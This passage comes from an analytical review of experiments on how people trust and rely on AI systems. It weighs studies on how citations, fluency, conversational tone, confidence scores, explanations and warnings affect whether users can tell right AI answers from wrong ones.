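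Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In a 2021 study by Bansal and others, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations hadn't improved their decisions, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that they were, but that this harmed their decisions very little. Their decisions suffered mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have barely helped.

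The deception-detection experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, by Lai and Tan, had a different problem. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten almost every group's actual performance, and even a rational user would have gained little from also considering the human judgments. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. In the remaining study, on predicting rearrests, people's reliance was closer to the ideal level when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

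The discrimination losses are best read as upper limits. Nearly every case in these experiments was unique, so no one could count how often the AI was right on cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues' main method instead treats the observed outcomes as the true probabilities. Their rational user therefore effectively knows in advance which answers will turn out to be right, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases, which gives a lower and more realistic benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

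### What users could have known

Comparing participants with a rational user is fair only if they had the information a rational user would need. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, point out that taking an umbrella because of a forecast may be a good decision even if it doesn't rain. They argue that researchers should score participants against the best choice given the available information and tell them in advance how the scoring works.

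Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out what they should have done. In the hotel review experiment, for example, participants knew they would earn 12 cents for each correct decision but not how accurate the AI was, and the AI was right on only half of the reviews they saw. It is therefore hard to say how often a sensible person should have followed it.

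The objection applies even more directly to RAIR, RSR and sensitivity, because all three score people's decisions by their outcomes. Suppose a label correctly indicates that an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, and a user accepts it. These measures will count that decision as a mistake one time in ten.

Experimenters can meet the objection by telling participants the system's accuracy and the payoffs, or by calculating the benchmark only from what participants could see. Telling participants makes the experiment less like ordinary use, since most products don't give users either piece of information. A company may reasonably want to know how much its real users lose without this information, but it shouldn't call the loss irrational.

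### Reliance without trust

The effort of checking answers, like a heavy workload, can affect reliance separately from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes research in which people weigh this effort against the benefit of getting an answer right. They are less likely to over-rely on AI when it might lead them to send their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Habit also matters. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a questionnaire that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI, although a thoughtless user and a reflective one might accept the same answers.

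Randomly assigning who sees a badge deals with much of this problem. Careless users will then be about equally common in both groups, so a reliable difference in acceptance must come from the badge. The badge might still not work by increasing trust, because it could just make checking seem unnecessary. A patient who takes the wrong dose is harmed either way, but designers need to know the cause, because correcting users' beliefs about accuracy won't help people who are too busy to check.

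The evidence suggests that stated trust and reliance are only moderately related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI system explained only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Some of the rest is surely measurement noise. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38 to 44 percent of participants went from approving an expert's view to rejecting it after talking to an AI, whichever version they used. Of the dimensions of trust analyzed, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it.

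Self-confidence may explain part of the gap. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators didn't use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An expert and a novice with the same trust score could therefore behave differently.

Sometimes people rely more on the source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students relied heavily on AI even though they distrusted it for its made-up facts and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. The study attributes this to social barriers that discourage students from asking an expert and don't exist with a chatbot. Under Lai and Tan's definition of trust as how often people follow the machine's prediction, these students would count as trusting AI. Scharowski criticises that definition for confusing trust with reliance.

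The timing and wording of the trust question may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust and their reliance on AI. It instead relates the trust people report after one decision to whether they accept the AI's advice on the next. This is a more sensible test because trust can change with every answer.

In the hotel review experiment, people switched to right advice more often with highlights, but their stated trust was almost the same (4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 without highlights). A questionnaire alone would not have shown this change in behaviour. People with higher trust scores switched to right advice slightly more often but resisted wrong advice slightly less often. We would expect this if a trust score reflects a user's bias towards accepting advice more than their ability to tell right advice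 from wrong.

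## Do citations, fluency and tone raise trust regardless of accuracy?

A developer can give a chatbot citations, smoother prose or a friendlier tone without making its answers more accurate. To test whether these changes raise trust, researchers usually keep the content of the answers the same and change only how they look or sound. If trust rises, the study shows that presentation can raise trust without improving accuracy, but not that people ignore accuracy, because accuracy didn't vary.

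### Placebo explanations

The idea that an empty cue can work predates chatbots. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier ahead of them if the request included a reason, even when the reason was only that the person had to make copies. When the request was for 20 pages instead of 5, only a real reason helped. People seem to respond to the mere form of a reason when little is at stake and pay more attention to its content when the favour is larger.

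In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested explanations in a prototype app that recommended meals. Thirty people saw either no explanation, a real one or a "placebic" one that conveyed no information. People trusted the app about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed all but a very large difference.

Explanations can also mislead. In 2020 Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender to advise on bail. They wrote explanations that closely matched the model's predictions but attributed them to other features correlated with race and gender. People with legal knowledge were far more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender than when it included them. The relevant standard here is fairness, and the model was equally unfair whichever explanation people saw.

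Research on fluency, meaning how easily people can take something in, has found a similar effect. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. A modern chatbot writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so fluency probably has very little validity as a cue to which answers to believe.

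### References, highlights and user ratings

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several cues on a much larger scale, with 4,927 participants who fairly closely matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

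Li and Aral kept the text of each answer the same and randomly assigned people to see it plain, in the style of a traditional search result, or with one of four additions: references, coloured highlights that marked how certain each statement was, a rating from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. People then rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

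| Comparison | Difference in trust (1 to 7) | Converted to 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| References, compared with none | +0.091 | +1.5 |
| One invalid reference, compared with all valid | −0.021 | −0.4 |
| Highlights, compared with none | −0.157 | −2.6 |
| Low-certainty highlights only, compared with both kinds | −0.338 | −5.6 |
| Poor user rating, compared with good | −0.213 | −3.6 |
| Explanation, compared with none | −0.011 | −0.2 |

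The user ratings are the clearest case of an uninformative cue. Li and Aral randomly chose the percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful, from 65 to 95 percent for a good rating and from 5 to 35 percent for a poor one. The percentage was therefore unrelated to the quality of the answer, yet it affected trust more than twice as much as references did.

The evidence that references raise trust is somewhat weaker than the main analysis makes it look. That analysis gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral ran a stricter check, repeatedly reshuffling who had been in which group and counting how often chance alone produced a difference this large, and the p-value rose to 0.03. Their finding that people trust AI search less than traditional search was not statistically significant under the same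 check (p = 0.27), although people were still less willing to share the AI answers with a friend.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust equally whether they are valid or invented. For seven of the nine answers, they made a version with one reference replaced by a broken or irrelevant link. They left out the other two because Google's own answers to those questions were already faulty. Each participant saw three of the seven answers with the bad link. Trust was 0.021 points lower for the altered answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

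This doesn't quite establish that validity makes no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so a single bad link might cancel half the benefit of having references. The other links in each answer were good, so an answer whose references were all invented might have fared worse.

Few participants could have noticed a bad link. People who saw references clicked only about once more for every three answers than people who saw plain answers, so most links must have gone unopened. They spent the longest on the first answer, but even there a bad link had no detectable effect on trust.

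The conclusion that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low" is harder to accept. One version of the highlighting marked high-certainty statements in green and low-certainty ones in orange, while the other used only orange. Nobody saw only green, so the experiment did not measure the effect of high-certainty highlighting alone. The mixed version also seems to have had hardly any effect, judging by the two figures in the table. If each version made up half of the highlighted answers, orange alone lowered trust by 0.33 points and the mixed version raised it by 0.01. If orange alone made up only a third, the mixed version lowered trust by 0.04.

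Orange highlights seem to have lowered trust and green ones to have roughly made up for it, which is what a designer would want. Li and Aral put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so some loss of trust may well have been justified. It would be a mistake to group highlights with broken links as cues that distort trust.

The effects are also small. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, a fall in accuracy from 97 to 76 percent lowered trust by about 10 points out of 100 when people saw no explanation. References raised trust by 1.5 points here. The questionnaires and tasks differed, so the comparison is very rough, but it gives little support to the idea that citations affect trust more than accuracy does.

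### Zero, one or five citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations were relevant, and for others they were random links taken from other people's questions.

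Ding and colleagues found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages related to the chatbot's finished answer, so even these were not its sources. The researchers did not vary or measure how accurate the answers were.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so a single citation produced most or all of the increase.

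After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. That leaves a rise of only 0.13 points for random citations, although they report that trust rose even when the citations were random. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of roughly 0.1, and probably more because each person gave ten ratings, so random citations may not have raised trust at all.

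This result may not contradict Li and Aral, even though it suggests that relevance matters, because it is unclear how most participants could have known whether their citations were relevant or random. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. In the other answers, random and relevant citations looked the same. The difference of 0.27 points seems too large to come from so few checks, so part of it probably reflects chance differences between the people in each group.

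People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, which they summarise as "anti-monitoring", meaning that to trust someone is partly to stop watching them. On this account, citations can raise trust by letting people check an answer, even if nobody does.

The correlation fits the account but doesn't show whether suspicious people check more or checking makes people suspicious. People who checked a random citation didn't detectably lose trust in the answers that followed, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But there were so few checks that a modest loss would have been hard to detect.

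### A more conversational chatbot

Tone is another cue that a developer can change without changing the facts. *Chat but Verify* (Maggie Liao and Sundar, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. (Sundar also co-wrote the 2022 framework for warranted cues, but with a different Liao.) Everyone received false advice, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the assistant more when its style was highly conversational.

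The experiment also varied whether people could verify the advice. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the advice before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. The compulsory button is better evidence that clicking lowers trust, because people who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with.

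A larger problem is that all the advice was false. In this experiment, a tool that helps people recognise falsehoods would lower their trust, and so would a tool that makes them doubt everything. Telling the two apart requires including some true advice. Judging the effect of tone does too. If a conversational style also raises trust in correct advice, it might persuade a patient to see a doctor when they would otherwise ignore the warning.

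Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied both tone and accuracy. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a GPT-4.1 chatbot to help. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, with the order and selection randomised. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. To keep the facts the same, Yazan and colleagues wrote the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them.

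People could also search the web, which makes the experiment more realistic than one in which they can only accept or reject what the chatbot says. Most agreed to install a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited.

Warmth made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, with an estimated increase of 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.03). That would raise a 50 percent chance of agreeing to 67 percent. Yazan and colleagues present this as one way warmth increases overreliance.

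But the estimate for right answers was almost the same, at 0.66, which would take the same person from 50 to 66 percent. Its p-value was 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so only the result for wrong answers counts as statistically significant. Still, there is no sign that warmth affected wrong answers more than right ones. In terms of signal detection theory, warmth seems to have shifted people's bias towards accepting answers without changing their sensitivity, much like the "verified" badge in the invented example.

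People's agreement depended more on whether the chatbot was right than on its tone. In the analysis of all six questions together, a right answer raised agreement by 1.12 on the log-odds scale, and a warm tone raised it by 0.47, which was not quite significant. If agreement started at 50 percent, a right answer would raise it to 75 percent and a warm tone to 62 percent. Someone who read only the result for wrong answers might overestimate how much a few emojis swayed people.

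Participants were free to look things up, so the effect of accuracy doesn't mean they could recognise errors just by reading the answers. How often they looked things up depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked ordinary websites less, and they agreed with the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong.

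Warmth also had no detectable effect on checking, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out a sizeable one. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth didn't detectably lower the accuracy of people's final answers. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The experiment leaves a gap in the evidence on the causal view because every participant's chatbot was right half the time. It can show how people respond to right and wrong answers, but not whether they would trust a more accurate chatbot more. It also used questions that chatbots often get wrong because sources conflict. One question was which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a species of mosquito instead of a particular tigress.

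### When politeness helps

Politeness does not always make people more gullible. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a polite or neutral chatbot that sometimes supplied false information. In a signal detection analysis, users of the polite chatbot were slightly better at spotting the errors.

This is compatible with the other two experiments. Maggie Liao and Sundar measured trust in advice that was always false, so they could not measure sensitivity. Yazan and colleagues found a shift in agreement, but a chatbot's manner could in principle make people accept more answers overall and also make them slightly better at telling which to accept. Politeness also differs from warmth, since a chatbot can be courteous without using emojis or compliments.

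The improvement was small, so it would be premature to make chatbots polite as a safety measure. The result is more useful as a warning against making them curt. A designer might do that after reading that a conversational tone raised trust in false advice, but a curt chatbot could leave users no better at spotting errors, or slightly worse.

### Mental shortcuts

Psychologists often explain the effect of surface cues by distinguishing two ways of judging a message. People can examine its content, which takes effort and some knowledge of the subject, or use a shortcut, such as "experts are usually right" or "long answers are thorough". They tend to use shortcuts when they lack the time, the knowledge or a reason to care. The patient in Vera Liao and Sundar's 2022 framework uses such a shortcut when he or she takes the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

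Some of the results are consistent with people responding to the presence of a citation rather than the evidence behind it. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Citations also raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology, who may be less able to judge an answer on its merits.

Other results fit the shortcut explanation less well. In Li and Aral's data, references did not have a stronger effect on people who rarely used AI. People also spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references, although a shortcut should save time. The explanation of how AI search works had no average effect on trust, even though it assured people that high-quality web results helped to reduce errors. If people generally took explainability for competence, this text should have raised trust. However, it described the system in general,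 and the shortcut may apply only to explanations of a particular answer.

The shortcut that explains the effect of a conversational tone is equally uncertain. Liao and Sundar attribute it to people relying less on the "negative machine heuristic" when they talk with something that seems less like a machine. This heuristic is the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. But in an earlier conference abstract of the same experiment, they attributed the effect to a different shortcut, "social presence", the sense of being with another person.

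Both could be at work. The evidence that tone affects trust is much better than the evidence about why, because the experiment randomised the assistant's tone but not the mental shortcuts people used. Researchers can ask people how machine-like an assistant seemed and check whether their answers statistically account for the extra trust, but many related impressions would also appear to account for it.

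Trusting a cited answer without opening the links may also be reasonable. Suppose a person has found that a chatbot's answers are right 85 percent of the time with citations and 75 percent without. That person should be 10 percentage points more confident in a cited answer, and opening every link would waste time. An experimenter who then attaches random links removes a correlation between citations and accuracy that the person had good reason to rely on. The person's extra trust is then unwarranted on the causal view, even though their reasoning was sound.

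User experiments can't measure cue validity, meaning how strongly cues such as citations are connected to accuracy in real products. Even if the connection is strong now, developers may learn to add citations to poor answers, much as dubious websites acquired privacy seals.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

People respond to accuracy, at least when errors are big enough. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024, *Fakes of Varying Shades*) varied how much false content an answer contained. People rated genuine answers as the most accurate, answers with minor errors lower, and answers with major errors lowest. Denecke and Gabarron's participants also accepted accurate health replies far more often than inaccurate ones. The claim that surface cues raise trust "regardless of accuracy" is therefore well supported if it means that these cues can raise trust in a wrong answer, but unsupported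 if it means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones once a citation is attached.

The important question lies between the two: whether a cue makes trust more or less sensitive to accuracy. Answering it takes the crossed design, with a strong and a weak version of the same system, and three kinds of interface:

- no citations;
- the citations that the system really produces, good and bad;
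- the same citations shuffled between answers, so that they look right but support nothing.

The shuffled citations serve as the placebo, so any trust they add comes from the look of a citation. If people are free to open the citations, any further difference in trust between shuffled and real ones comes from what the citations contain.

Real citations might be as uninformative as the badge on the invented medical question assistant or as useful as its confidence label, but a mixed result seems more likely. Suppose they raised trust from 70 to 88 for the strong version of the assistant and from 70 to 75 for the weak one. Trust would track accuracy better, with the tracking slope rising from 0 to 13 ÷ 30 = 0.43, but users would also trust the weak version more than before, although it is right only 60 percent of the time.

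For each version, the experimenters should also record which answers people accept, to measure sensitivity and bias. Participants should not be able to answer the questions from memory, and they should lose something if they decide wrongly. Otherwise the experiment may resemble the request for five photocopies, where an empty reason was enough to get people to agree.

Such an experiment would need nearly 11,000 people for the four groups that compare real citations with none, and about 16,000 if it also tested shuffled citations. Li and Aral's stricter check implies a standard error of about 0.042 for the effect of references, with roughly 800 people in each group. An 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction as large as that effect (0.091 points) would therefore require about 2,700 people per group.

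Testing whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones takes far fewer people, because each person can see both kinds of answer with and without citations. Li and Aral compared valid and invalid references this way, with a standard error of only 0.014 from 785 people. A company that can't recruit thousands of users could start with this kind of test. It would learn whether citations help people judge a particular system's answers, but not whether they would notice if the company replaced that system with a worse one.

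## Do confidence displays, explanations and warnings help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Unlike a friendly tone, a confidence score, an explanation or a warning can give users information about an answer. If people use this information, they should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just become more or less trusting.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

Language models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, so it matters whether users notice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking participants to name the city in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants then saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own. The AI was right 70 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for people without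 help. Its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

In the first experiment, 126 people worked through ten practice photographs and then said whether the AI seemed underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI answered correctly, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one. Random guessing among the three options would average 14 of 42. Participants were never told which answers about the photographs were right, so they could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own.

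In the second experiment, another 126 people read a statement about the AI's calibration before they started. They also learned whether each practice answer was correct and, at the end of practice, how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. Everyone in both experiments then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

| AI's confidence | Information about calibration | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
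|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Too low | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| About right | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| About right | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Too high | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too high | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The rates of misuse (following wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice) evidently have different denominators, since a group that adopts 57 percent of advice can't also reject 73 percent of the right advice. The rates are therefore useful only for comparing groups.

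When the AI was overconfident, people accepted more of its advice, and the extra advice they accepted seems to have been wrong unusually often. The AI was slightly more accurate than the participants, so accepting more of its advice at random should have helped them a little, but they gained less instead. Perhaps people have a rough idea of what a low score looks like, so a score of 60 percent may put them off a wrong answer, but 70 percent may not.

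Telling people that the AI was overconfident led them to follow less of its wrong advice but also to reject more of its right advice, and their gain in accuracy hardly changed. The warning may have led them to overcorrect. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the overconfident AI's real gap was 10.

That can't explain the result for the underconfident AI. People who learned that an AI is more accurate than its stated confidence suggests should trust its answers more, but they trusted them less than the uninformed group did. They seem to have treated "unconfident" as a general criticism. Li and colleagues didn't test the statement without the feedback, and they compared informed and uninformed people across two separate experiments, so we don't know the effect of the statement alone.

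Confidence labels can also mislead people about individual answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On eight puzzles it gave a right answer with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence, and on seven it did the reverse. After people saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles and by 2 on the seven.

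Fregosi and colleagues take this as evidence that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions, but it is better evidence that people follow labels whether or not the labels are accurate. Someone who accepted every high-confidence answer and rejected every low-confidence one would have judged the AI correctly on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. Everyone saw labels on all 20 puzzles, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

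### How finely to show uncertainty

A single confidence percentage may be too crude for a long answer that is partly right and partly wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

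One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. The fourth group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. The table gives the share of answers that people agreed with and the sensitivity (d′) calculated from those shares.

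| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 1.02 |

None of the displays detectably changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and final accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in every group. The shaded words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about six points each, which is odd for a display of uncertainty. Perhaps the unshaded words looked as though someone had checked them.

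The diagram had a different drawback in that people who saw it opened fewer links and ran fewer searches than people who saw no uncertainty information, although they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside help. If so, they should have been more accurate, or at least faster, but neither improvement was detectable. The diagram may only have felt like a substitute for checking.

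The scores may have given users little useful information, so it is too early to blame the users. The researchers deliberately kept scores of ordinary quality, including overconfident ones, and did not report how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The word-level scores also reflect how likely the model was to choose each word, rather than whether the statement is true. A word can score low because a synonym was also likely, even when the fact is right, and every word of a false statement can score high.

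### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help more than a score because a reader can look for mistakes in it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. In one case, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted twice. People who noticed contradictions like this often asked more questions or rejected the answer.

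Participants also used sources to catch errors. In 11 cases, they reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until the sources showed that it had assumed the wrong board size. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

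The main experiment tested these observations on 308 people. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right on half the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both, or neither.

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones. Designers would want the effect sources had, because a general rise or fall in trust can't produce it. People were more confident in their own answers with either cue, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed the difference.

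In experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust, but accuracy didn't vary. Kim and colleagues found that sources can also help people reject wrong answers, but they asked participants not to search the web themselves, so the links were the only way to check. People who can search, or who are in more of a hurry, may benefit less from the links.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker because Kim and colleagues didn't add or remove the contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

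More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily help people judge answers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that split answers about scientific papers into separate claims and marked which claims the papers supported and what the answers had left out. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the language model less than when they used ordinary citations, but they edited its text about as much with either interface. They were short of time, and some found the extra information cluttered. The amount of editing doesn't show whether they removed errors, so it is unclear whether their lower trust was better informed.

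### Explanations in a quiz tournament

Experts playing to win might make better use of cues than paid volunteers. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. In part of each game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 43 percent for the teams' first answers to 82 percent for their final answers.

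Confidence scores contributed very little to this improvement. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93 percent confidence and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87 percent. Different developers had built the systems, and there was no basis for comparing their scores. A researcher who reviewed recordings of the games judged that confidence scores had guided only 2.2 percent of decisions about AI answers. Of the decisions they guided, 52 percent were right, but this figure is very rough because it comes from a few dozen decisions at most.

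Teams most often relied on whether the two AI systems agreed. When both gave the same right answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when only one AI was right. But when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 percent of the time.

Explanations mattered more than confidence scores, at least when they were specific. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when the explanation cited particular clues in the question. In one game, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95 percent confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80 percent confidence. The players correctly chose the second answer because its explanation cited the text of the question.

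Gor and colleagues then compared the features of explanations that predicted a right answer with those that predicted the players' choices. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the AI had understood the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, as rated by a language model. Quotations and similarity to the question's wording were better predictors of the players' choices. Only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both. In the lens model's terms, players gave too little weight to some valid cues.

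These are correlations, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. An AI may find it easier to cite clues when it knows the answer, and players may switch more readily on questions they find hard. An experiment that randomly added or removed the references to clues would show whether they help.

The effect of an explanation can also depend on when people see it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Explanations raised reported trust only among people who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first also made people more likely to accept wrong advice, the opposite of what earlier researchers had hoped.

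Each explanation in Spillner and colleagues' study listed the three facts about a student that most strongly favoured the AI's prediction, and none that counted against it. This limited how much the explanations could help people notice when a prediction was wrong. Many explanations from language models are also one-sided, which may be why they so often raise agreement with right and wrong answers alike.

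### When language models judge the explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Language models turned numerical data about each forecast into short, readable explanations, and the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged them. The results can suggest hypotheses about users but are not evidence about them, because no people took part.

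Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, the explanations never detectably improved accuracy. In one task, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was. Some saw its real explanation and others saw a placebo, the explanation of a different week's forecast.

| Explanation | Correct judgments | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |

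The placebo explanation raised confidence about two thirds as much as the real one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the increase with the placebo was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

In one task, the researchers corrupted some of the forecasting program's inputs, for example by making past consumption unusually low in winter, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no explanation, but only 15 percent when they saw one. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance.

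The judges also recognised slightly more of the reliable forecasts with an explanation, 98.3 percent instead of 95 percent. These figures give a d′ of about 1.1 with or without explanations. With explanations, the judges were more willing to call any forecast reliable, but about as good at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. That is still dangerous if missing a failure could have serious consequences. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, so that a fluent explanation doesn't obscure it.

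### Warnings that answers may be wrong

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it can't show which answers are wrong, and it might make people doubt all of them.

Nahar and colleagues also tested a warning. They had 419 people each rate 18 answers, some genuine and some with minor or major errors, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Half of the participants saw a note with every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

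| Answer | Without warning | With warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Minor errors | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Major errors | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and barely changed ratings of genuine ones. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and those with major errors grew from 1.42 points to 1.70, an increase equivalent to about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The warning therefore helped people tell genuine answers from false ones, but only slightly. People also disliked more of the answers when they saw the warning, but there was no detectable change in how often they liked or shared them.

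The false answers may have been easier to spot than most real mistakes. The researchers had ChatGPT invent them as part of a game. One was that the sun looks pale violet from space, and a more extreme version was that space agencies keep its neon-green colour secret. A warning can prompt people to look harder, but that helps only if they can recognise something in the answer as wrong. It might do little to help them spot a plausible but incorrect drug dose.

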